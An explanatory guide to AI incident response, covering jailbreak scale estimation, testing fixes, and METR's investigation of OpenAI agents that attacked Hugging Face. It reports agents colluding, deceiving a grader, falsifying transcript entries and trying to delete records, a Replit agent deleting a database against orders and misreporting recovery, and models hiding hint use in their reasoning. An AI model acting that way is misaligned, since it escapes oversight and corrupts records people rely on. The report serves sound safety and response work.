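| Agent outside its permitted scope | Did the agent connect to any address that was not on its permitted list in the last 24 hours? | Network records that the agent cannot edit | Stop the run and revoke its credentials |
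| Agent outside its permitted scope | Has an agent in any other run used the same route in the last 30 days? | The same records for all other runs | Pause every run that can reach that route |

The question for testers covers faults like GPT-4o's flattery. For an agent, the threshold is a single connection, because one may be enough to break into another company. If the team can't answer either of the agent questions within the hour, it should act as if the answer were yes. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts has the same purpose.

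### METR's questions about the Hugging Face attack

The best real example comes from the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, which began in an internal evaluation. On July 28, 2026, METR published a post on how to investigate incidents like it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to find out which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards. They should also find out how the agents' reasoning changed, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also wanted to know, for example, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. It acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first investigation could provide basic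 facts sooner.

The next day, METR and OpenAI agreed on a narrower investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists its seven questions, which in shortened form are:

1. Which models took part, and were they in internal use, only for testing, or not meant for release?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were their key actions, and in what order?
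4. How did the agents reason, and how did this change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did different copies of the models collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones in METR's post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. Records can settle the first two fairly cleanly. The last three depend on the undefined words "active", "significantly" and "contribute". The lack of definitions didn't matter much for collaboration, because about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which is significant on any definition. It mattered more for concealment, where a narrow reading found that at least 20% of the agents in the data were clearly interested in tampering with their own transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

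None of the seven questions is tied to an action. For example, the list does not commit OpenAI to respond differently depending on whether the agents concealed their actions. This is understandable, since METR was trying to explain an attack that was already over, but it makes the questions less useful as a model for a response team.

The agreement left out three topics from METR's post: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, which excluded the earlier message boards and the later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems.

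A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* complained that the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. The complaint seems fair about the wider pattern, which OpenAI had also failed to check before its July 7 restart. The narrow scope is easier to defend given the time available, because three researchers could not have answered everything well in six days at OpenAI. METR also published the list of exclusions, so readers can see the gaps. The agreement would have been better if it had specified who would answer each excluded question and by when.

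### What fixed questions miss

People busy answering a list of questions may overlook something that isn't on it, as OpenAI's staff did with the agents' message board. The U.S. Army expects staff to receive reports unrelated to the task that produced them, and wants staff to pass these to whoever might need them.

A response team can also keep a standing question, "What have we seen that doesn't fit?", with an owner and a deadline like any other. For example, the investigator the lead has left unassigned could collect odd observations from the whole team every six hours. Any observation that two people can't explain becomes a new question with its own owner. The lead can make room for these by dropping questions that no longer bear on a pending decision.

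The other danger is that the team measures something convenient instead of what it wanted to know. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls a question misaligned when its literal wording diverges from its intent. A proxy is useful only if it is closely connected to the real thing, as credible news reports are when people use them to settle a bet on an election. The number of accounts using a jailbreak is only loosely connected to harm. A news story could add thousands of curious people who ask for nothing dangerous, and skilled users could reword the technique and drop out of the count while the danger grows.

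A second measure helps if it would fail in a different way from the first. As well as counting the accounts that used the known wording, the team could count dangerous answers, whatever wording produced them. If the two counts conflict, at least one is misleading. The Army similarly combines different kinds of sources because an enemy who can fool one may not fool another.

The lead should also be free to act below the threshold. If the count is 1,300 but three of the accounts are being used to ask detailed questions about a particular power station, the lead shouldn't wait for 300 more. It seems sensible to make this freedom one-sided, as Anthropic does when it lets staff raise a provisional severity level but not lower it. The lead could then switch off uploads early on judgement alone, but would need written agreement from someone outside the product team to keep them on once the threshold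 is reached.

Some questions are worth asking even though a number can't answer them. For example, reducing how the agents reasoned to a percentage would lose most of what is interesting. The team can still give such a question an owner and a deadline, and accept a written description as the answer.

### Testing the questions in exercises

A tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an invented crisis, can show whether a team's questions work. Most published exercises involving AI have had other aims. In June 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA held a four-hour exercise that SecurityWeek describes as the agency's first with the private sector on AI security incidents. The companies included Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. CISA did not disclose the scenario, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), so outsiders can't reuse it.

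In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran exercises about losing control of a model at a leading AI laboratory. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that the exercises showed monitoring and response lagging well behind what models can do. An invented scenario is weak evidence about real monitoring systems, though the events of July 2026 fit the conclusion. The institute has also defined warning levels, from normal operation at Level 0 to a fundamental loss of control mechanisms at Level 5.

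RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes the most relevant exercises for thresholds. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional government-backed model for large-scale cyberattacks. Participants in all three sessions debated what pace and scale of attacks would make this a national crisis rather than a routine problem. Such a threshold is much easier to discuss before the attacks start. In the second round, the organisers introduced a rival model with the same abilities, few safeguards and weights that anyone could download, which removed the government's leverage over the developer. Withdrawing the first model once attacks reached a threshold would then have achieved much less, so a team should check that the action attached to a question would still help.

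No AI developer appears to have published a detailed account of its own incident response exercises from 2025 or 2026. A useful exercise could be simple. The organisers would put traces of an invented jailbreak into a copy of the logs, give the team its templates and time each answer. If a count takes four hours because an engineer has to wait for permission to read the logs, asking for it every hour is useless until the developer changes the permission. The organisers could also plant one strange detail that no template covers, such as a message from one agent to another, and see whether anybody reports it.

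## How can the team measure the scale of an incident and test a fix?

By hour 12 of the invented jailbreak, the team had linked 800 accounts to the technique. Some may belong to people who only quoted it to ask what it was, and other people may have used it in ways the team's searches missed. A count of flagged cases can therefore include false positives and omit real cases, and the team has to estimate the two errors separately.

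The team also has to decide what to count, because many more people get one forbidden answer than get thorough help. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which 339 people got past an early classifier on one question about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight questions. For the invented jailbreak, the team counts a conversation as a real case if the technique got the model to give an answer that its safeguards should have blocked.

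### Sampling by group

Suppose a classifier has checked all 10 million conversations from the first 12 hours and flagged 12,000. Many of these flags would have appeared without any jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of Anthropic's classifiers flagged 0.05% of real traffic over a month, which would be 5,000 of these 10 million conversations.

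The staff can't read 12,000 conversations in time, so they read 400 chosen at random and judge 240 of them to be real. The estimate for the whole flagged group is

12,000 × (240 ÷ 400) = 7,200

Another random 400 would have given a slightly different share. If *p* is the share of real cases in a sample of *n* conversations, the 95% interval is approximately

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 400, this gives 60% plus or minus 4.8 percentage points, or about 6,600 to 7,800 real cases. An interval calculated this way contains the true number about 95 times in 100. Halving its width would take four times as many reviews.

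Real cases are harder to count among the other 9,988,000 conversations, which the classifier did not flag. Suppose the staff read a sample of 3,000 of them and find no real case. The classifier may still have missed some. If a share *p* of these conversations were real cases, a sample of *n* would contain none with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so statisticians use 3 ÷ *n* as a 95% upper bound on the share when a search finds nothing, a method called the rule of three. Here the bound is 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%, which allows for up to about 10,000 missed cases.

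The total could therefore be anywhere from 7,200 to 17,000, and the classifier could be catching nearly all the real cases or fewer than half. To lower the bound from 10,000 to 1,000, the staff would have to read about 30,000 unflagged conversations without finding a real case. At two minutes each, that would take about 1,000 hours.

The staff can get a better estimate by reading more conversations from groups where missed cases are likely. Suppose 100,000 of the unflagged conversations scored just below the classifier's threshold, and that the classifier has missed 5,000 real cases, 4,000 of them in this group. A sample of 3,000 drawn at random from all the unflagged conversations would include only about 30 from the group, and about one time in five it would contain no real cases. If the staff instead take 1,000 of their 3,000 conversations from the group, they should find about 40 real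 cases, suggesting roughly 4,000 in the whole group.

The team must then scale up each group separately. If someone pooled the results and applied 40 in 3,000 to all the unflagged conversations, the estimate would be about 133,000, more than 25 times too high. Concentrating on the suspicious group leaves only 2,000 reviews for everything else, which raises the upper bound there to about 15,000. That seems acceptable on the first day, when finding examples of what the classifier misses matters more than proving that little is left.

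Planting known cases takes less work than reading thousands of ordinary conversations. Anthropic pays outside testers to break its safeguards and planned to run its monitoring on their attempts to see how many it detects. If testers used the invented technique successfully in 50 conversations and the classifier flagged 40, it would be catching about 80% of real cases, and the total would be around 7,200 ÷ 0.8 = 9,000. But testers may not write the way users do. If the users who worry the team most are better than the testers at disguising their requests, the classifier will be catching less than 80%.

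### When reviewers disagree

The interval of 6,600 to 7,800 covers only sampling error and does not allow for mistakes by the reviewers. Suppose two people read the same 400 flagged conversations and agree that 200 are real and 120 are harmless, but disagree about the other 80. The estimate is 6,000 if all 80 are harmless and 8,400 if all 80 are real. That range is wider than the original interval, and reading more conversations would not narrow it.

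In cybersecurity, some of this disagreement between reviewers is unavoidable. Anthropic says that whether work in its high-risk category is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation. A transcript often doesn't contain that information, so two careful reviewers can reach different verdicts on the same request. The team can write down a rule for common disputes, have two people read the same part of the sample, and report the number of disputed cases separately.

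Mistakes matter even more in the unflagged group because real cases are so rare there. If reviewers mistook one harmless conversation in 1,000 for a real case, they would report about three cases in 3,000, and the team would calculate 10,000 missed cases that did not exist. A second reviewer should check every positive from that group before the team uses the results to estimate a total.

### Estimating how many accounts nobody has seen

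If each of the 800 known accounts had five of these conversations, that would explain only 4,000 of the estimated 7,200 real cases. Either these accounts use the technique more often than that, or other accounts use it too.

Ecologists have a method for counting animals they can't all catch, called capture-recapture. They catch some animals, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch and see what share of it carries a mark. A response team can do the same with two detectors. Suppose the 800 accounts come from two searches of the logs. One looks for the technique's wording and has found 600 of them. The other uses a classifier that reads the model's answers and has found 400, with 200 accounts on both lists. The classifier has found a third of the accounts that the wording search found. If it also finds a third of all accounts, its 400 are a third of the total:

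estimated total = (accounts found by A × accounts found by B) ÷ accounts found by both

600 × 400 ÷ 200 = 1,200

This suggests that about 400 accounts have escaped both detectors. Chance alone would move the estimate by about 100 in either direction.

The larger danger is that both detectors miss the same kinds of account. Suppose there are 2,000 accounts, and 800 of them use the technique in a language that neither detector handles. Among the other 1,200, the wording search finds half and the classifier finds a third, independently of each other. The team would again see 600 accounts from the search, 400 from the classifier and 200 found by both. It would again calculate a total of 1,200, and could not tell from these counts that it had missed 800 accounts.

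When accounts that are easy for one detector to find are also easy for the other, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. The estimate will be too high if one detector covers mainly the developer's website and the other mainly a cloud platform, because they will share few accounts. For a jailbreak, an underestimate seems more likely, since almost any detector can easily find crude copies of a public post. In that case, the team should treat 1,200 as a minimum.

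Using detectors that work in different ways helps. Cunningham and colleagues compared two classifiers that read the text of a conversation with a probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal activity as it writes. When human testers tried to get information about weapons of mass destruction, the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. A probe and a text classifier should therefore make a better pair for this purpose than two text classifiers. They are not fully independent, though, because Anthropic trained both on the same kind of data.

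None of these methods covers conversations that nobody logged, so it is better to give the estimate for logged traffic and state what share of all traffic that is. Suppose the developer stores no conversations for customers who account for a fifth of its traffic. The team could add a quarter to its estimates to include them, but it would have no evidence that those customers' conversations are like everyone else's.

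### Reading a growth curve

A doubling time turns two counts into a rate of spread:

doubling time = hours between the counts × ln 2 ÷ ln(later count ÷ earlier count)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The number of known accounts rose from 200 at hour 6 to 800 at hour 12, so the doubling time was 6 × 0.693 ÷ 1.386 = 3 hours. If the count at hour 18 is 1,300, the doubling time has lengthened to about 8.6 hours. The formula assumes growth by a steady percentage. If the technique instead spreads to 500 more accounts every six hours, the doubling time will keep lengthening even though the pace hasn't changed, so the team should also look at new accounts per period.

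Late logs can make steady growth look like a slowdown. Suppose the true total doubles from 400 accounts at hour 9 to 800 at hour 12, but because records from one cloud platform arrive several hours late, a search at hour 12 finds only 60% of the 400 newest accounts. The team sees a total of 640 and calculates a doubling time of 4.4 hours instead of 3. Someone might then wrongly conclude that a temporary measure is working.

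The error comes from comparing a complete count of the earlier hours with an incomplete count of the latest ones. The simplest remedy is to leave the latest hours off the graph until their records have arrived. If the delay is regular, the team can also correct for it. For example, if 60% of records normally arrive within three hours and the team has counted 240 new accounts by then, it can estimate a full count of about 400.

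An improved detector, by contrast, makes the count jump. After an upgrade, the team can run the new detector over the old logs and redraw the whole curve, or run both versions side by side for a few hours to see how much their counts differ. If the logs have expired, only the side-by-side comparison is possible, which is a reason to keep the old detector running for a while after the new one works.

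### How many trials does a fix need?

An engineer tries the technique 20 times against a new filter, and the filter blocks every attempt. By the rule of three, the technique could still be working up to about 15% of the time (3 ÷ 20). To claim with 95% confidence that the filter blocks more than 99% of attempts, the team needs about 300 trials without a success. If the filter blocked exactly 99%, it would get through 300 trials without a miss slightly less than 5% of the time:

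0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

Supporting Anthropic's statement that its new Fable 5 classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases would take at least 300 trials if no attempt succeeds, or about 475 if one does.

The trials also have to vary, because sending one prompt 300 times tests only that prompt. To test the technique, the team should combine it with many different harmful requests. The team should repeat the trials on every platform where the fix is supposed to be live.

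Even if a fix really blocks 99% of attempts, people can still get through by trying again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 69 attempts has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers may do better by changing the wording each time. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), one attack with no filter in place worked on about 60% of single attempts and on 91% of requests when the attacker could retry. One input filter cut the single-attempt rate to 25%, but cut the rate with retries only to 60%. A team that reports only single attempts will make its fix look better than it is, so it should also let testers retry as often as a determined user would.

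The team also needs to test variants of the wording, preferably ones that the engineers who built the fix haven't seen. It should measure how often the fix blocks harmless requests, too. If the fix blocks none of 3,000 harmless requests, the rate is probably below 0.1%, by the same rule of three.

The team can measure this better by running the new filter on live traffic without letting it block anything, and counting what it would have blocked. Anthropic did this with the classifiers that flagged 0.05% of traffic, using a month of conversations from December 2025. An earlier generation had refused 0.38%. At those rates, a filter in the invented example would interrupt 5,000 or 38,000 conversations in 12 hours. A response team won't have a month, but even an hour of traffic would provide more than 800,000 conversations.

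A filter's false alarm rate can be much higher for a particular group than it is overall. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. A filter against weapons questions might interrupt only one conversation in 2,000 overall and still make the system useless to a chemistry teacher. The team should therefore test the filter separately on the kinds of work closest to the forbidden subject.

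### Research on rapid response

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of fixing jailbreaks quickly, rather than preventing them entirely, in *Rapid Response*. They gave a defence one or a few successful examples of each of six known jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each strategy, aimed at different harmful requests, and the researchers used these to retrain a classifier that checks users' prompts.

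Given one example of each strategy, the best method cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, averaged over three models. It cut the success rate of unseen variants by 93.6%. For one strategy, the training examples hid requests in a letter-shifting cipher or in number codes, while the variants used Morse code. Without the imitations, attacks on the retrained classifier succeeded 12% of the time across both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

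These percentages are reductions from the attack's success rate before the fix. If a jailbreak worked half the time before the fix, a 93.6% reduction would leave its variants working about 3% of the time, so someone who can retry will soon succeed. The same researchers tested filters made of text patterns, which are quick to write. These did well against the original attacks but noticeably worse against variants. Such a filter seems suitable for the first hours, while the team retrains a classifier. Retraining caused little increase in refusals of ordinary requests, although the researchers suspect this was partly because the original classifier had never seen that kind of request.

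Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the approach assumes the developer can recognise a jailbroken answer after sending it, which is often the hard part of an incident. They also say it suits misuse that needs long, repeated help, because the developer then has time to act. If one answer is enough to cause serious harm, a fix that follows the first example comes too late.

Later studies have mostly tried to automate this adaptation. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that existing guard models blocked as little as 12% of attacks they had not been trained on. Its own system treats unfamiliar-looking prompts as possible new jailbreaks and learns from them, and it blocked all the test attacks after a median of two updates. After adapting, it scored 85% on older data, using a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Llama Guard, an existing guard model trained in the same way, scored 80%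 and took twice as long to adapt. A response team should rerun its old tests after every fix, because learning about a new jailbreak can make a classifier worse at detecting old ones.

*Test-Time Immunization* (2025) adapts the defence while the model is in use. Attack success fell as the system saw more attempts. However, the study counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so an answer that apologised and then complied would also count. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which builds its own store of knowledge about attacks, detected 93.9% of attempts from more than ten families of jailbreak. This is good for a general defence, but if the misses were independent, someone who tried 11 times would have an even chance of escaping detection at least once.

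Anthropic paid people to find new attacks on its production classifiers, which is a harder test than the collections of known attacks used on these systems. In about 198,000 attempts and over 1,700 hours, testers found one serious weakness, defined as a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions. Testers had found five in the previous version in 569,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues present the new version as the most robust they tested, but the counts are too small to establish that. At the previous version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce one weakness or none about half the time. Experts outside the paid programme had also found universal jailbreaks for the previous version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

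Companies say less about how quickly they can deploy such fixes. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that adjusting its classifiers to fix a gap can often take between one and ten days, and that addressing attacks that expose a fundamental weakness may take weeks or months. A technique that doubles its users every three hours will spread widely before even the fastest fix arrives, so the temporary measures have to last until then.

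OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a faster process for a related problem. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. OpenAI trained a model to invent such attacks against the agent in its Atlas browser. In one, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The company can also feed real-world attacks into this process, which would give a response team a ready supply of variants to test. OpenAI published no success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't judge how much it helped.

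### When is the incident over?

OpenAI thinks prompt injection will probably never be fully "solved", and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. A team should therefore close an incident when ordinary monitoring can handle the attacks that still work, because a team that waits until no jailbreak works might never close it.

No developer appears to have published numerical criteria for this. For the invented jailbreak, a reasonable set would be:

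- The permanent fix is live on every affected model and platform, and about 300 varied trials on each have produced no success.
- Testers who didn't build the fix have tried new variants, with retries, and their success rate is below a limit that the team set beforehand.
- The estimated number of new real cases has stayed at its usual level for seven days, with the same detectors throughout and the latest, incomplete hours left out.
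- The incident lead has lifted each temporary measure or given it an owner and an end date.

Meeting all four would still leave a good deal of uncertainty. Suppose the staff read 3,000 unflagged conversations a day during the final week and find no cases. The chatbot handles 140 million conversations that week, so the rule of three still allows for up to about 20,000 missed cases. The team can say that the known technique now works in less than 1% of attempts and that staff have found no sign of continued use, but it can't rule out that someone is using a variant. It should therefore agree on what would reopen the incident, such as one confirmed success with the technique on the live product.

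The fix also doesn't affect the answers people already have. In Anthropic's main scenarios for chemical and biological weapons, an attacker needs weeks or months of work, so the harm from an answer given at hour 5 could appear long after the team has returned to its usual jobs. Someone needs to keep the list of the most worrying accounts and know whom to call if one of those names turns up again.

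## Can the team trust what the system says and records about itself?

Any estimate a team makes from its logs depends on the logs being accurate. In a mass jailbreak the team can usually assume they are, because a chatbot that only answers questions can't edit the developer's database, though the logs may have gaps that the model didn't cause. An agent that can run code, however, may be able to change the records of its own work. Investigators can also ask either kind of system what happened, but it will usually answer confidently whether or not it has any information about the incident.

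### Ranking the evidence

The team can decide how far to trust a piece of evidence by asking how much the system could have influenced it. The table lists evidence in order, starting with what a system can influence most.

| Evidence | How the system could shape it | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Its answers when questioned | It writes them after the event, in response to the investigator's wording | Leads that somebody can check |
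| Its chain of thought | It writes this during the event and may leave things out | Finding plans and likely motives |
| Transcripts | The developer's software records them, but a capable agent may interfere with what the software receives | The order of actions |
| Logs from separate infrastructure, such as network records | Only by getting into the logging system | Whether and when an action happened |
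| Records held by outside parties | Only by getting into their systems too | Confirming decisive facts |

Evidence such as network logs is harder to fake than an agent's chain of thought, but often less informative. A network log can show that the agent contacted a server at 14:05, but only the chain of thought is likely to reveal why.

A record can also fall in the ranking during an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure, so they may also have been able to reach some of Hugging Face's records, even though it was an outside party. For each record, the team should therefore ask what the system could access at the time, not what its designers intended.

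### Asking the system what happened

On August 11, 2025, the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, a chatbot made by X's parent company, xAI. The news agency AFP reported that Grok then told users that X had suspended it for accusing Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza, but also attributed the suspension to technical bugs, X's policy on hateful conduct, and wrong answers that users had reported. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok didn't know the reason.

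Musk had an interest in playing down the affair, but he was probably right about what information Grok had. A model's answer depends on what it learned in training and on the text it receives with the question. Neither would normally include a decision that X's staff or software had just made in a separate system. Grok could search posts on X, but many of those came from people who were also guessing. So it could write a fluent explanation with no more information than its users had.

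The second case looks more like eyewitness testimony. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, although he had told it to make no changes. When he asked about recovering the data, the agent claimed that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version. Ars Technica's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) reports that the rollback worked when Lemkin tried it himself.

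The agent had deleted the database, but it could find out whether a backup survived on Replit's servers only by checking, as Lemkin did. A response team that relied on the agent's account might have given up on recoverable data or overwritten the backup while rebuilding.

Models' explanations of their own answers are also unreliable. When someone asks a model why it gave an answer, it generally writes an explanation that fits the conversation so far, without looking up a record of its earlier calculations. The explanation can therefore be plausible but wrong.

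Questioning a system can still save time if it produces something checkable. If an agent claims to have copied a file to an outside server, investigators can look for the file. Asking in the original session is better, if that is safe, because a new session doesn't contain the earlier messages. Investigators should save their exact questions, since a leading question tends to get the answer it suggests. Asking again in ten new sessions is an easy test. Conflicting answers mean that some are wrong, but agreement proves little because the same model wrote all ten.

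### How far to trust the chain of thought

A model writes its chain of thought while it works, before anyone has asked it to explain itself, so the chain of thought is better evidence than a later answer. It can still be incomplete. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's suggested answer or an answer hidden in the question's data. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so a complete account of its reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

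In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for following a planted hint to a wrong answer. The model learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

These models are now old, and the test was demanding in that a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it. Breaking into another company takes many steps, so a model that plans such an attack probably has to write much of the plan down. The evidence from July 2026 fits this view. OpenAI found that its agents were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automated grader. METR searched its whole set of transcripts for agents that reasoned about manipulating their own chain of thought, and found no evidence of it.

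METR isn't sure why the agents didn't falsify their reasoning, even though many of them were trying to falsify the record of their actions. It suggests that they may have learned in training that graders ignore their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought. If so, the agents were candid because of how OpenAI trained them, and different training could make agents less candid.

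A search for reasoning about concealment also misses any concealment the model doesn't write about. OpenAI has since said that monitorability, roughly how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning, fell in GPT-6 Astra. A team investigating a newer model therefore shouldn't expect reasoning to be as revealing as it was in July. Although an incriminating chain of thought is a good reason to act, an innocent-looking one is only weak evidence that the model behaved well.

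### What METR and Redwood Research had to work with

The fullest public test of an AI system's records came when two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack. Although the attack came out of an internal evaluation with unusually good records, the investigators needed three visits to OpenAI's offices, totalling six days, to get a nearly complete set.

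OpenAI had planned a single visit, from the evening of July 29 to July 31. It first provided about 80 selected transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board that the agents had improvised on the package server. When the researchers asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and all 1.2 million entries, which made up just over 70,000 messages and files because agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The entries arrived late on the last day. The researchers wrote in their first draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

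OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and 6 to clear up questions about the data, and on August 15 and 16 to study a larger set. By the end they had reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each dataset. They also couldn't question or test the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it meant nobody could rerun it under slightly different conditions to find out what had triggered its behavior.

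### Testing whether the records were complete

An investigator can't tell from a pile of transcripts how many others are missing. METR's solution was to compare the transcripts with the message board. Every message must have come from somewhere, so if the transcripts were complete, each message should match an action in one of them. The test had three steps:

1. Choose 100 messages at random from the board, leaving out files.
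2. Search all the transcripts for the run that wrote each message and, if possible, the exact action.
3. Calculate the share of messages with a match.

METR first tried this on the second visit, with about 285 transcripts. Fifteen of the 100 messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and METR found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with a sample of 2,000 messages, keeping about 300 that were clearly about the attack. It found the writers of 25% of these and, allowing for missed matches, concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the activity.

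OpenAI had chosen those 285 transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, a method that mostly finds more of what investigators already know about. For the third visit, OpenAI instead included every run of the hacking test, by either of the two models involved, that had touched the main board that week. This search returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which were in the first set.

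METR drew another 100 messages and repeated the test. This time it found the exact action behind 93 of them and linked six more to a particular agent, which left one with no known writer. Most of the six were sent after a transcript had cut off or during a stretch that a restart had erased. In two cases, METR identified the writer because the agent later expressed puzzlement in its reasoning about messages it had apparently sent but did not remember.

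METR concluded that the agents in its set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it. The second figure is lower because parts of some agents' transcripts are missing. As a check, METR separately estimated that the restarts had erased 3–4% of the activity, which is consistent with the tracing test.

These figures are less exact than they look because they come from only 100 messages. If 93% of messages match an exact action, the true share could be anywhere from about 86% to 97% from sampling error alone. One unmatched message in 100 barely supports a claim of "over 95%". A sample of 300 would have been more precise, but 100 was more than enough to show that the new set was far more complete than the old one.

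The improvement mattered because, if an important event appears in only one transcript, a set with 30% of the activity will miss it about 70% of the time. METR did not discover until its third visit that agents had successfully falsified some entries. On that visit, it had the larger set and a search for tampering.

The test has a weakness that a team copying it should know about. Because it samples messages, it gives most weight to the agents that wrote the most. Suppose 700 agents wrote 100 messages each and another 300 wrote two each. If the transcripts of all 300 quiet agents were missing, the set would still cover

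70,000 ÷ 70,600 ≈ 99%

of the messages, although 30% of the agents would be absent. This probably didn't happen here, since OpenAI's search would have found an agent that had used the board even once. A team with a less reliable search could also choose 100 agent names at random from the board and check how many have a transcript.

The test also misses activity that never reached the board. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through the package server. METR thinks this is plausible but didn't check it carefully. Some agents also exchanged files through outside services, which METR believes carried a small minority of the relevant communication.

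### Reconstructing the time of each action

Investigators need accurate times to work out which agent discovered something and which ones copied it. METR's transcripts gave only approximate times for the start and end of each run, and OpenAI said it didn't have enough time or computing power to recover timestamps for every action.

METR estimated the remaining times from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example when it checked the date on its computer. It assumed that each step between two such moments took the same amount of time. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:30 at step 160, METR would estimate 14:10 for step 120. The estimate would be wrong if one of those steps had taken 20 minutes.

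To test the method, METR hid each known time in turn and estimated it from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster, which makes them easy to estimate.

The known times also came from the transcripts, so an error there could have affected both the estimate and the check. To rule this out, METR asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Ten were moments when the agent had seen the time, and METR's figures for these were right to within a few seconds. The other ten lay between such moments, and METR's estimates were right to within a few minutes. Ten good results show that the method works in ordinary cases, but as many as a quarter of such estimates could still be badly wrong.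 If an investigation depends on whether one agent acted two minutes before another, the team would need the exact times of those two actions.

### Had the agents altered the records?

METR found clear evidence of falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7%, where the transcript showed something other than what the agent had done or received. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because METR's search missed some cases it knew about from other evidence. All the cases METR saw were small and obvious tests. The agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had solved their tasks.

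Many agents also tried to delete or rewrite earlier entries. METR saw none succeed, but it can't rule it out, because a successful deletion might leave no trace. It argues that agents would probably have progressed from small tests to large-scale falsification through some intermediate stage, and it found no intermediate cases. This argument is reasonable for the week METR studied but weaker for the days afterwards, when agents gained more access to OpenAI's infrastructure.

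The message board has a similar problem. Agents sometimes tried to edit or delete messages, apparently without success. But by July 19 agents had administrator rights on the machines that hosted the board, and OpenAI didn't copy it until July 20. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed anything important, partly because they had little reason to. If OpenAI had copied the board on July 13, METR would not have needed to rely on this argument.

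OpenAI's own report is more reassuring than METR's. It states that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both reports could be right if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR received. Or OpenAI's staff may not have noticed the entries METR found. Either way, a team should find out before an incident which copy of a record its monitors read and whether an agent can affect it.

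A 7% share of altered transcripts sounds worse than it is for most purposes. Suppose each transcript has 1,000 entries and each altered one has five false ones. The chance that an entry chosen at random is false would then be

0.07 × 5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.035%

or about one in 2,900. Broad findings, such as how many agents joined the attack, would hardly change. But the agents wanted to falsify the entries that would show whether they had cheated. An entry that clears an agent of wrongdoing is therefore much more likely to be false than an ordinary one, and it needs confirmation from somewhere else.

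### How independent was the investigation?

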